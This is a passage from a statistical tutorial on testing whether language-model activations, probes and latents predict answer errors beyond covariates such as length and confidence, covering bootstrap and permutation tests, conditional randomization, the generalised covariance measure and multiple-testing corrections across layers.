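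The method takes a lot of computation. Bates and colleagues suggest 200 random divisions, and Cao and Stringer calculate that with five folds this takes 3,000 model fits. If the team counts its search over 128 locations, with five penalties and five inner folds, as part of fitting the model, each fit involves 3,200 probes and the total reaches 9.6 million probes. Cao and Stringer found a way to compute the interval from a single fit, but only for squared error and models such as ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed linear function of the training outcomes once the penalty is set. Logistic regression does not have this property, and neither does a model chosen by a search.

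### Resampling the search

A bootstrap can include refitting and the search by rerunning everything, including the cross-validation, on each resample of questions. But a resample contains many questions more than once, and dividing it into folds at random can put one copy of a question in the training set and another in the test fold. For a given question in a test fold, the number of other copies in the resample is roughly Poisson with mean 1, and with five folds each copy lands in a different fold with probability 0.8. About 55% of test questions (1 − e^(−0.8)) would therefore also be in the training set. This leakage inflates the gain, just as splitting the folds by answer does.

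The team can easily prevent this by assigning folds by the original question, so that all copies stay together, or by training on the questions that were drawn and scoring the 184 or so that weren't. With either method, each model learns from fewer distinct questions than in the original study. This usually lowers its gain, so it is safer to use the resamples only for the spread and keep the original nested gain as the estimate.

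Copies cause problems even without a leak, because they add no new evidence. In one setting, Hai and Li deliberately drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680. Their folds grouped sentences by context, which should have kept the copies together. The spread of the AUROC on random numbers was still 1.92 times the formula's value, and even the test with the widened standard deviation gave 12% false positives.

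*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis, 2018) describes a way to resample the search without refitting any models. The team runs ordinary cross-validation once and saves the held-out predictions of the baseline and all 128 larger models. For each resample of the questions, the team picks the candidate with the largest gain on the questions in the resample, then records its gain on the questions left out. The average of the recorded gains estimates the gain after correcting for selection, and their percentiles give an interval.

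If every location is useless, this estimate will be close to zero on average instead of 0.016. The resamples also show how often each location is selected. The correction is approximate because the probes that predicted the drawn questions may have been trained on the left-out ones. Each recorded gain comes from only about 184 questions, so even if the same candidate were selected every time, the percentile interval would be about 1.3 times as wide as the ordinary bootstrap's. The interval still omits the variation from refitting the probes, because the saved predictions never change.

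### When the baseline is an estimate too

The missing variation has mattered in at least one recent analysis of activations. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tested whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. Braun trained a probe at every layer to separate those questions from reference questions that the model had probably not seen, then checked whether the probe's accuracy changed with depth as he expected from memorization.

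Braun compared two tests at the 5% level in simulations with no contamination. A bootstrap over questions with the fitted probe held fixed gave false positives in 3% to 9% of datasets, depending on the setting. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels and refits the probe each time, gave false positives in 2% to 2.5%. Theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the evidence is weak because each setting had only 40 to 60 datasets. With so few, a rate near 5% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so 9% is not clearly above 5%.

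His results on real models are stronger evidence. A probe can separate two sets of questions because their wording differs, even if the model has memorized neither. Braun therefore split the reference questions into two halves with different surface features, measured how well probes told the halves apart at each layer, and subtracted the result as a correction. He applied the test to models whose developers had deliberately put some of a benchmark's test questions into the training data, either 7 or 50 times. One of four tests was significant (p = 0.0075), oddly for the model that had seen the questions only 7 times.

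The permutation test had treated the correction as a known number, although it depended on a random split. When Braun recomputed the correction with eight different splits, its standard deviation in that test was 1.31 times that of the permutation results. Including both sources of variation multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 1.31²), or 1.65. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to z = 2.43, and dividing by 1.65 gives z = 1.47. Braun's own calculation gave p = 0.0745, and he withdrew the finding.

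The new p-value is uncertain because a standard deviation estimated from eight splits is typically off by about a quarter, which would put p between 0.04 and 0.10. The eight splits also use the same questions, so their spread measures only how much the correction depends on the split. Averaging over many splits would remove most of that variation, but not the uncertainty from having a limited number of reference questions.

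The baseline's score, which is subtracted to get the held-out gain, is also an estimate. The paired bootstrap accounts for how that score varies with the test questions, but not with the baseline's own training data, folds and penalty. The omitted variation is probably small for a logistic regression on three covariates and 1,600 answers, but it may not be for a more flexible baseline, such as gradient-boosted trees tuned on the same data. Refitting both models on each resample, with all copies of a question in one fold, shows how large the omitted variation is.

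## Permutation tests that account for the covariates

A bootstrap interval shows how much a gain might vary from one sample of questions to another. To see what gains would look like if the internal feature had no value, the team can run a *permutation test*, in which it randomly rearranges part of the data so that the feature can't help, recomputes the gain, and repeats this many times. It is hard to remove the feature's own contribution while leaving the covariates' in place. This section covers the case where the team tests a single candidate that it named before seeing any results.

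### The p-value and the added 1

Let *T* be the observed gain and *T*₁, …, *T*_B the gains in *B* rearranged datasets. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of *T*_b at least as large as *T*) / (*B* + 1).

If the null hypothesis is true and the rearrangement is right, the real dataset is one more draw from the same process, so *T* is equally likely to have any rank among the *B* + 1 gains. With 999 rearrangements, the chance that 49 or fewer of them reach *T* is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The p-value is therefore valid by the definition in Hemerik (2026, *Multiple Testing*), which requires that, under the null hypothesis, the chance of a p-value of *c* or less is at most *c*, for every *c*. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) points out that the team can also count the real dataset as one of the rearrangements and report the share of gains that reach *T*.

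Researchers often leave out the 1 and divide the count by *B*. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that the false positive rate at level α then becomes (⌊*B*α⌋ + 1)/(*B* + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At the 5% level this is 9.5% with 20 rearrangements and 5.1% with 1,000. The excess with 1,000 hardly matters for one test, but leaving out the 1 can also produce p-values of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth calculate that 1,000 rearrangements for each of 30,000 genes would give about 30 zeros even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove a zero. With the 1 included, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so reporting 0.001 requires at least 999 rearrangements.

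### Shuffling the labels or the feature

The simplest permutation test shuffles the right-or-wrong labels across all the answers, but this can go wrong. In an invented example, a team has 200 answers, half to hard questions and half to easy ones, and an internal feature that is either high or low.

| | Feature high | Feature low |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 72 of 90 wrong | 8 of 10 wrong |
| Easy questions | 2 of 10 wrong | 18 of 90 wrong |

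The error rate is 80% on hard questions and 20% on easy ones, whether the feature is high or low, so the feature adds no information beyond difficulty. But across all 200 answers, 74% of answers with a high feature value are wrong, compared with 26% of those with a low value, a difference of 48 percentage points. When the team shuffles the labels, the difference averages zero with a standard deviation of 7 points, so the p-value will be as small as the number of shuffles allows.

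The team has rejected the hypothesis that nothing predicts errors, but that hypothesis is already false because difficulty predicts them. *An Empirical Comparison of Parametric and Permutation Tests for Regression Analysis* (2017) similarly notes that shuffling the outcomes in a regression tests the null hypothesis that every coefficient is zero.

Using the held-out gain instead of the raw difference avoids this false positive, because the baseline already includes difficulty, but shuffling the labels still gives the wrong null distribution. In the running example, a baseline fitted to shuffled labels would have an AUROC near 0.5 and three weights that are pure noise. Adding a fourth noisy weight would reorder the answers a lot, and by a rough calculation the AUROC gains would have a standard deviation of about 0.007. With the real labels, the baseline's weights are large, so a useless feature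 with a weight near zero barely changes the order. Its gains should therefore vary much less than the gains from shuffled labels, and a test that uses the shuffled gains can miss a real gain.

Shuffling the feature across answers preserves the covariates' relationship with errors but breaks their relationship with the feature. In the table, a shuffled feature would be high on about half of the hard questions instead of 90%. Suppose the test statistic is the feature's weight in a linear regression, and the covariates explain 75% of the feature's variance. The weight's standard error is then twice as large in the real data as in the shuffled data, because the real feature is harder to separate from the covariates. A one-sided test at the 5% level would give false positives about 21% of the time.

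Dividing the weight by its standard error largely corrects this, but doesn't help if the baseline assumes the wrong shape for a covariate's effect. For example, a feature that tracks the square of the answer length can improve on a baseline that includes only a linear term for length. Shuffled copies of the feature no longer track length, so they don't improve on the baseline, and the test rejects the null hypothesis even though the feature contains only information about length.

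### Shuffling within strata or within a question

In the small example, the team could shuffle the feature separately among the hard questions and among the easy ones. The shuffled differences then average 48 points, the same as the observed difference, and the p-value is about 0.6. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a *local permutation test*. The test moves values only between rows with identical covariates, and needs no model of how the covariates affect the feature or the outcome.

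Two answers rarely have the same length and token confidence, so researchers usually sort answers into bins by these covariates and shuffle within each bin. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, point out that this loses the guarantee. Among answers of 200 to 300 tokens, the longer ones may still be wrong more often, and a feature that correlates with length will then predict errors inside the bin. Narrower bins reduce the problem but soon contain too few answers. In the running example, ten levels each for length, confidence and difficulty would divide 2,000 answers among 1,000 cells. Many cells would contain a single answer, which the team couldn't swap with any other.

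The running example also has natural strata, the four answers to each question. If the team sampled all four from the same prompt with the same settings, they are exchangeable. Shuffling the feature values among them holds constant everything about the question, including aspects of difficulty that the team's rating misses. This is a strong design for a feature that the team reads at the end of the answer. It is useless for a feature read at the last token of the question, because all four answers share the same value, so every shuffle returns the original data and *p* = 1.

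The test also concerns a narrower claim, that the feature separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute almost nothing to the test. The four answers to a question still differ in length and confidence, so a feature that only tracks answer length can pass.

When a feature has one value per question, the team should shuffle those values between questions of similar difficulty, so that all four answers to a question still share one value. Shuffling values between individual answers would make the null gains vary too little, for the same reason that resampling individual answers makes a bootstrap interval too narrow.

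### Shuffling residuals and drawing new labels

Freedman and Lane proposed a method in 1983 that does not need matching covariates. It shuffles only the part of the outcome that the baseline leaves unexplained:

1. Fit the baseline to the real outcomes. Save the fitted value *f*ᵢ and the residual *r*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ for each row.
2. Shuffle the residuals and add them back to the unshuffled fitted values, which gives new outcomes *y*ᵢ* = *f*ᵢ + *r*_π(i), where π is the shuffle.
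3. Fit the baseline and the larger model to the new outcomes and record the gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then compute the p-value as before.

The covariates predict the new outcomes about as well as the old ones, and the feature keeps its relationship with the covariates. Only the link between the feature and the residuals disappears.

The method assumes that the baseline has the right form and that the errors have the same distribution on every row. According to *Panning for Gold* (2016), it is exact only when the estimated residuals equal the true errors. In practice it can still work well when a good deal has to be estimated. *Permutation testing in high-dimensional linear models* (2020) adapts it to cases with more covariates than rows. The paper reports appropriate false positive rates in all its simulations, including some with unequal error variances, but the covariates were always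 normally distributed.

Freedman and Lane's method suits graded scores better than right-or-wrong labels, which it handles badly. Permuting the residuals could give an answer with a fitted error probability of 0.9 the residual of 0.8 from a wrong answer with a fitted probability of 0.2. Its new outcome would be 1.7, and AUROC has no meaning for such an outcome. The residuals are also not interchangeable, because a label has a variance of 0.25 when the error probability is 50% and about 0.05 when it is 95%.

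The team can draw new labels from the baseline by marking each answer wrong with the baseline's predicted probability that it is wrong. It then refits both models on these labels, records the gain and repeats. If conditional independence holds and the baseline's probabilities are correct, the drawn labels have the same distribution as the real ones.

That condition is hard to meet. If the baseline misses a nonlinear effect of answer length, labels drawn from it will lack that effect, and a feature that tracks the effect will appear to help only on the real labels. A baseline that overfits gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1, which makes the drawn labels too easy to predict. Calibration plots for each covariate (observed error rates against predicted ones) can reveal both problems.

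A third problem is that drawing labels separately for the four answers to a question ignores whatever makes those answers fail together beyond the measured covariates. Suppose the labels within a question have a correlation of 0.3 after accounting for the covariates, and the feature has one value per question. The standard deviation of the real fitted weight is then √(1 + 3 × 0.3), or 1.38, times its standard deviation in the drawn data, so a one-sided 5% test gives false positives about 12% of the time. To account for this, the team can add a random shift for each question to the baseline, estimate how large these shifts are, and draw one shift per question for all four answers.

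### Drawing a new feature

In *Panning for Gold*, Candès and colleagues instead keep the real labels and covariates and draw a new feature. For each answer, their *conditional randomization test* draws a value *H*ᵢ* from the distribution of the feature given that answer's covariates, without using the label. It then computes the gain with *H** in place of *H*, repeats both steps *B* times and uses the same formula for the p-value.

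Under conditional independence, the label gives no information about the feature once the covariates are known. The real feature is then a draw from its distribution given the covariates, as the artificial features are, so the real and artificial datasets are interchangeable.

This argument requires no assumption about how errors depend on the covariates. If the real feature tracks the square of the answer length, the drawn feature does too, and it improves a baseline that is linear in length by the same amount. A poorly specified baseline therefore no longer produces a false positive. However, the team has to know how the feature depends on the covariates.

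That exchange can work well for language models, because the team can estimate this dependence without marking any answers. It can run the model on many more questions and record only the activations and covariates. Berrett and colleagues describe the same advantage in genetics, where genomes are plentiful but records of who has a disease are expensive.

The number of unmarked answers the team needs depends on the model of the feature. Berrett and colleagues prove that the false positive rate exceeds its nominal level by at most the *total variation distance* between the true and estimated distributions of the whole feature column, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. For a normal linear model with *k* parameters, *n* marked rows and *N* unmarked ones, this distance shrinks in proportion to √(*nk*/*N*), and working out the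 constant gives a bound of roughly ½√(*nk*/*N*). With 2,000 marked answers and 5 parameters, the bound is 0.16 for 100,000 unmarked answers and 0.05 for a million.

These figures are for the test statistic most sensitive to errors in the model, and they apply when the model has the right form and rows are independent. Berrett and colleagues expect ordinary statistics to be less sensitive. Still, estimating the distribution is realistic only for simple features. The team can model a probe's score by regression because it is a single number. A latent needs two steps, one to model whether it is active and another to model how strongly. A whole activation vector would need a joint distribution over thousands of numbers.

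Berrett and colleagues reduce the dependence on the model with their *conditional permutation test*. It rearranges the observed feature values instead of inventing new ones, and favours arrangements that suit the covariates. If *q*(*h* | *c*) is the estimated density of the feature given the covariates, the probability of a permutation π is proportional to

∏ᵢ *q*(*h*_π(i) | *c*ᵢ).

There are far too many permutations to list, so the test pairs up the rows at random and decides for each pair whether to swap the two values. The odds of swapping rows *i* and *j* are

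*q*(*h*ⱼ | *c*ᵢ) *q*(*h*ᵢ | *c*ⱼ) / [*q*(*h*ᵢ | *c*ᵢ) *q*(*h*ⱼ | *c*ⱼ)].

Suppose two answers have feature values of 3 and 1, the covariates predict 2.5 and 1.5, and the feature is normally distributed around its prediction with a standard deviation of 1. The odds of a swap are e⁻² to 1, so the test swaps the values with a probability of 12%. If the covariates predicted the same value for both answers, the probability would be 50%, as in ordinary shuffling.

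Berrett and colleagues used 50 rounds of random pairings in their simulations. They first run the procedure from the real data to reach a central arrangement, then generate every copy from that arrangement, which keeps the real data interchangeable with the copies. Using too few rounds leaves the copies so similar to the original that the test can detect little, but it does not cause false positives.

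Because the test only reorders the feature's observed values, it doesn't require knowing the feature's overall distribution, only how that distribution shifts with the covariates. This is useful for latents, whose values often have awkward distributions. Berrett and colleagues prove that when each test uses the statistic that most inflates its false positives, the inflation is no greater for the conditional permutation test than for the conditional randomization test. In their simulations with simple statistics, the permutation test's false positive rate was often far lower.

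### Why every test needs an assumption

Each of these methods needs either matching covariates or a model of something. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no test can avoid this. If a test has a false positive rate of at most α for every continuous distribution in which *H* and *Y* are independent given *C*, then its chance of rejecting is also at most α for every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given *C*. This holds at any sample size, so a 5% test of this kind would detect a real effect at most 5% of the time.

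The proof works by hiding the feature inside the covariate. Suppose an answer has a covariate of 0.4137 and a feature of 0.52. Changing the covariate to 0.413752 barely alters it, but the last two digits now give the feature's value, so the feature adds nothing to the new covariate. If such changes are made far enough down the digits, a test that often rejected on the original data will reject just as often on the altered data, where the null hypothesis is true. Only the covariates have to be continuous for this to work. If difficulty were the only covariate and had three levels, the team could test within each level.

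The theorem does not make testing hopeless, since nobody believes that confidence scores encode activations in their tenth decimal place. It means that a researcher has to exclude such cases by assumption, and should choose an assumption that others can check. Shah and Peters propose one about the quality of two regressions. Their *generalised covariance measure* works as follows:

1. Predict the outcome from the covariates, and take the residual *y*ᵢ − *f*(*c*ᵢ).
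2. Predict the feature from the covariates, and take the residual *h*ᵢ − *m*(*c*ᵢ).
3. Multiply the two residuals for each row to get *R*ᵢ.
4. Compute √*n* times the average of *R*ᵢ, divided by the standard deviation of *R*ᵢ, and compare it with a standard normal distribution.

The test needs no shuffling. It requires the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors in estimating the true averages to shrink faster than 1/*n*, along with some milder conditions, so each regression can be fairly rough. For example, with 2,000 independent answers and a feature residual whose standard deviation is 1, the statistic shifts by about 1 if both regressions are typically off by 0.1, always in matching directions. Halving both errors cuts the shift to about 0.25.

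The statistic resembles Clark and West's, which multiplies the baseline's error by the change in prediction from adding the feature, but this one also uses the second regression. If the baseline misses the curve in answer length but step 2 captures how the feature depends on length, the leftover feature no longer tracks the curve, and the baseline's mistake has little effect on the test. In the running example, the team should average *R*ᵢ over the four answers to each question and treat the 500 averages as the data.

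The test has no power when the dependence averages out to zero. If a latent is associated with more errors on easy questions and fewer errors, by the same amount, on hard ones, the products cancel. For the same reason, the test can also miss a latent whose very high and very low values are both associated with more errors. The team can add a transformed version of the feature, such as its square, if it chooses the transformation in advance.

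For a single probe score, this test and the conditional permutation test take little compute, so the team can run both. If only this test rejects, one explanation is that the model of the outcome fits poorly, which affects the validity of this test but not of the conditional permutation test.

### What to refit in each draw

If the team shuffles the labels or draws new ones, it has to rerun every step that used them. It retrains the probe, refits the baseline and the larger model, and chooses the penalties again. If the team had searched over layers, it would also have to repeat that search. When only the feature changes, the team can keep the baseline and refit just the larger model, provided the probe was trained on other questions. A probe trained on the same labels would produce scores that depend on those labels, and the argument for drawing a new feature would no longer hold.

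A common shortcut is to train the larger model once and shuffle the feature only in the test rows. This can make a useless feature look important. A penalized model often splits its weight between length and an activation that correlates with length. Shuffling the activation then makes the predictions worse, even though a model refitted without it would have used length instead and predicted just as well.

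Retraining a probe 999 times can be slow, but Braun avoids most of the work by using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. Let *X* contain the activations of the training rows for a given fold, and *y* their labels. The prediction for a test row *x* is

*x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*,

where λ is the strength of the penalty and *I* is the identity matrix. Everything to the left of *y* depends only on the activations, the folds and λ. The team can therefore compute it once for every row and stack the results into a square matrix Π, with zeros wherever two rows share a fold. The cross-validated predictions are Π*y*. For a new set of labels *y**, they are Π*y**, which is exactly what retraining all the probes would give.

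With 2,000 answers, each draw takes about four million multiplications. Braun estimates that 1,000 permutations for a 24-layer model and 2,000 items take seconds on a laptop, once the activations are available.

The trick works only if the predictions are linear in the labels. This rules out logistic regression and two-stage models that first train a probe and then weight its score against the covariates. The team could instead put the covariates and activations into one ridge regression, with a lighter penalty on the covariates, and compute one matrix for the baseline and another for the larger model. If the team tunes the penalty λ, it needs a matrix for each value and has to choose λ again for every permutation.

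### Controls with random labels, features and networks

Other randomized comparisons are common in research on probes and are useful, but they do not test whether a feature adds predictive information beyond the covariates. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks*, in which a probe learns randomized labels. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe does well on both, much of its accuracy may come from its capacity to learn arbitrary labels. Braun uses random labels mainly to find data leaks. If a whole pipeline appears to predict labels that are independent of everything, it probably splits or scales the data incorrectly. Neither method uses the covariates, so a highly selective probe can still detect only answer length.

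Another control replaces the activations with random numbers. If 3,584 columns of noise produce the same gain as the real activations, the gain comes from something other than the activations' content. But noise is unrelated to the covariates, so this control has the same weakness as shuffling the feature across all rows.

The random block must also have the same number of columns as the real one. Braun simulated a test that subtracts the score of a control block from that of the activations, which had 96 coordinates and no real effect. The test statistic was the largest difference at any layer. The false positive rate was 3% with 96 control columns, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. A probe on a wider block has more weights to estimate from the same data, so the wider controls scored worse and the activations seemed better by comparison.

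A third control replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Without correction for multiple comparisons, the analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to respond. The paper argues that interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. It proposes running the same analysis on many randomized networks and computing a p-value with the formula used here, where each *T*_b comes from one such network.

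The paper applies this to BERT, an older language model, and compares it with 100 random versions. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat chance by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but they weren't significantly better than probes of the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, were significantly better only at the middle layers. The paper cautions that the other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

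In another experiment, the paper predicted the coordinates of places from the activations for their names in a small model, Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. When the paper kept the embeddings and randomized the later layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomized ones, and by the final layers the trained model's R² was far outside the range of the randomized models.

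A random network therefore helps to separate what a model has computed from what was already easy to read in its input. A feature can pass this comparison without passing the one with covariates, and vice versa. Activations might outperform every random network and still add nothing to token confidence, which also comes from the trained model's computation. A random network's activations might improve on the covariates because they carry information about a question's topic that the team did not measure. If the trained model's activations added 0.015 to the AUROC in the running example and those of random networks typically added 0.010, the gain could still be useful for predicting errors. But most of it would be available without anything the model had learned, and the team would do well to look for the missing covariate in the text.

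## Correcting for many layers and latents

The permutation tests described so far apply to a candidate the team named in advance, but the p-value of 0.006 in the running example is for the best of 128 locations. There are several corrections for such a search, and the right one depends on what the team wants to claim.

### Matching the error rate to the claim

If the team claims that some layer adds something beyond the covariates, one false positive is enough to make the claim wrong. The team should therefore limit the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of at least one false positive among all the candidates tested. If the team instead wants a list of latents to study further, a few false positives do little harm, and it can limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the candidates it declares significant.

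When no candidate helps, every discovery is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. A procedure with a false discovery rate of 5% therefore has at most a 5% chance of declaring anything in that case. A non-empty list is reasonable evidence that some candidate helps, but much weaker evidence for any particular entry. If the team declares 200 latents at a rate of 10%, up to 20 may be false on average, and the procedure does not identify which ones. The rate also applies only to the whole list. If the team publishes the ten latents with the most convincing top examples, the false share among those ten could be much higher.

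The team must also decide which tests form the *family* that shares a correction. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) controls the false discovery rate across the layers of each model separately. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compares every pair of layers on how well each layer predicts activity in 416 brain regions. It corrects across the regions separately for each pair. A model with 12 layers has 66 pairs, so even if no region differed between any two layers, about three pairs could show at least one significant region.

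A separate correction is appropriate for a claim about one pair of layers. If the team would have reported a success in any of several families of tests, it should correct for them as a single family. *Mega-analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a guide to pooled studies of brain scans, likewise advises researchers to count every kind of measurement they test, not only the locations in each scan.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

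The *Bonferroni* correction multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates, *m*. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. If each of *m* useless candidates has an α/*m* chance of getting a p-value below α/*m*, the chance that at least one does is at most α, however the candidates are correlated.

In the running example, multiplying the p-value of 0.0062 by the 128 locations searched gives a corrected p-value of about 0.8. To be significant at the 5% level after correction, a location would need an uncorrected p-value below 0.00039, which corresponds to z = 3.36 and a gain of 0.020. In a search over 16,384 latents, a latent would need an uncorrected p-value below 0.000003, which corresponds to z = 4.52 and a gain of 0.027.

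*Holm's* procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the first by *m*, the second by *m* − 1, and so on. It stops at the first product above α. It controls the family-wise error rate at the same level as Bonferroni and never declares fewer candidates significant. But its first step is the same as Bonferroni's, so the team's best location still has a corrected p-value of 0.8 and the procedure stops there.

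The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure controls the false discovery rate at a level *q*. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, and declares the *k* candidates with the smallest p-values. An invented search over five locations, with α and *q* both at 5%, shows how the three procedures differ:

| Location | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
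|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni declares A, Holm declares A and B, and Benjamini–Hochberg declares A to D.

In the running example, the result of Benjamini–Hochberg depends on the p-values at the other 127 locations. If only the best location has a small p-value, its corrected p-value is again 0.8. But if 32 locations had gains of 0.0135 or more, their p-values would all be below 32 × 0.05/128 = 0.0125, and the procedure would find all 32 significant. This is plausible because gains at neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together.

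One lucky sample of questions can produce 32 similar gains, so they are not 32 separate pieces of evidence. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the expected share of false positives at or below *q* under a certain form of positive dependence. But when candidates are strongly correlated, the share in a typical list may be far from that average. Most lists may contain almost no false positives, and a few may contain little else. For arbitrary dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide *q* by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is 5.4 for 128 candidates and 10.3 for 16,384.

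### The maximum-statistic test

Bonferroni makes no use of the similarity between layers. A permutation method that Westfall and Young developed does. In the running example, it would work as follows:

1. Run the whole search on the real data and record the largest gain, *T*.
2. Create a null dataset by a method that keeps the covariates' contribution in place, such as drawing new labels from a well-checked baseline. Use the same new labels for all 128 locations.
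3. Rerun the whole search on the null dataset and record the largest of the 128 gains, *M*_b.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are *B* null maxima.
5. Compute the p-value with the formula for a single candidate, using the null maxima in place of that candidate's null gains.

The team can also compare any other location's gain with the same null maxima, which gives that location a corrected p-value. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on analyzing brain scans, explains why this controls the family-wise error rate. A search produces at least one false positive exactly when the largest statistic among its useless candidates passes the threshold. A threshold that the null maximum passes 5% of the time therefore gives a family-wise error rate of 5%.

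Using the same new labels for every location preserves the correlation between locations. If layers 17 and 18 make similar mistakes on the real data, they also do so in each null dataset, so the second layer gives chance few additional opportunities. The saving depends on the strength of the correlation. Suppose all pairs of the 128 locations have the same correlation, and all gains have the same standard error and are centred on zero under the null hypothesis:

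| Method and correlation | 5% cut-off for the largest z | Corrected p-value for z = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, any correlation | 3.36 | 0.80 |
| Maximum statistic, 0 | 3.35 | 0.55 |
| Maximum statistic, 0.5 | 3.10 | 0.19 |
| Maximum statistic, 0.9 | 2.39 | 0.04 |

The team's result would be significant only if the errors at different locations were very strongly correlated. The team doesn't have to know or model this correlation, because each rerun of the search reproduces it. The reruns also reproduce the slight loss from fitting a useless weight and the candidates' unequal standard errors, both of which complicate formulas for the expected maximum.

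Formulas that model the correlation between tests can badly underestimate the family-wise error rate. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* tested several methods on brain recordings from normal mice, repeatedly dividing the mice into two groups so that any significant difference was a false positive. One formula based on Gaussian random fields, applied pixel by pixel, had a family-wise error rate of 62% instead of the intended 5%. A version based on the t-distribution could achieve 5% but was sensitive to its assumptions, while permutation always controlled the rate.

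If candidates have very different standard errors, the team should compare z-scores instead of raw gains. Otherwise the noisiest candidates will produce most of the null maxima, and a modest but precisely measured gain is unlikely to reach significance. However, a latent that is active on only five answers can reach a high z-score by luck. This also happens in the null datasets, so the test remains valid, but the threshold rises for all the other latents. Dropping rarely active latents beforehand, without looking at the labels, improves the chance of detecting gains from the rest.

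### How many null draws

With *B* draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1). A Bonferroni correction over 16,384 latents sets the cut-off at 0.05/16,384, so the team needs at least 327,679 draws before any latent can pass. For a correction over 128 locations, the team needs at least 2,559. The maximum-statistic test gives a single p-value for the whole search, so the cut-off stays at 0.05. With 999 draws, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007, so the team needs more draws only if the result is borderline.

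*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) used 200 permutations to test each of five models' representations, and all five had the smallest possible p-value, 1/201 or 0.00498. Multiplying by five to correct for the five tests gives 0.025. With 11 or more representations, the corrected p-value would have exceeded 0.05 even if the real scores had been perfect.

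The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has the same problem. With 999 draws for each of 16,384 latents and *q* at 10%, no latent can count as significant unless at least 164 reach the smallest possible p-value.

When searching over latents, the team can avoid fitting 16,384 larger models per draw by replacing the gain with the sum of residual products from the generalised covariance measure. This takes about 33 million multiplications per draw, plus one refit of the baseline, so a thousand draws are manageable.

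### Naming more than one location

A significant maximum shows that at least one location helps. To identify others, the team can use the *step-down* version of the test, which improves on the maximum-statistic test just as Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni. The team removes the best location from every null draw, then compares the second-best location's statistic with the largest statistic among the remaining 127 in each draw. It repeats this process until a location is not significant.

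The step-down version rarely makes much difference because the expected maximum changes slowly with the number of candidates. If the team had already declared 40 independent locations significant, the cut-off for the remaining 88 would be 3.25 instead of 3.35. If the best candidate fails the ordinary maximum-statistic test, the step-down version declares no candidate significant either, because that test is its first step. The step-down version also requires the joint null distribution of the remaining candidates to be the same whether or not the removed ones really help.

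### Many models against one benchmark

Economists face the same problem when they compare many forecasting models with one benchmark. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, tests the null hypothesis that the best model in a search is no better than the benchmark. White notes that Bonferroni gives only an upper bound on the p-value, and builds a bootstrap that estimates the p-value directly. For log-loss gains in the running example, the *reality check* would work as follows:

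1. Make a table with a row for each of the 500 questions and a column for each of the 128 locations. Each cell holds the average gain on that question's four answers. Let *D̄*ⱼ be the average of column *j*.
2. Compute *V* = √500 · max *D̄*ⱼ.
3. Draw 500 rows with replacement, compute the new column averages *D̄*ⱼ*, and record *V** = √500 · max (*D̄*ⱼ* − *D̄*ⱼ).
4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of *V** values that are at least as large as *V*.

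Subtracting *D̄*ⱼ in step 3 centres every column on zero, as if no location helped. Resampling whole rows keeps the correlation between locations. White's data are time series, so he resamples blocks of consecutive periods; here each block is a question and its four answers. The method takes little compute because it uses saved predictions. White proves that, under certain conditions, the researcher need not refit the models on each resample.

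Including very bad models in the search weakens the test. The bootstrap treats every model as equal to the benchmark, so a bad model with noisy results can produce a large *V** even though it had no chance of being the best model. Hansen's 2005 refinement divides each average gain by its standard error and leaves clearly bad models out of the null distribution. It excludes models with a z-score below −√(2 ln ln *n*), or about −1.9 for 500 questions. The *AFE Week 4 handout*, a set of lecture notes on forecasting, says that dividing by the standard error matters more in practice. The exclusion matters little for the running example, where a useless probe score makes the model only slightly worse. It would matter if some candidates were whole activation vectors with thousands of weights.

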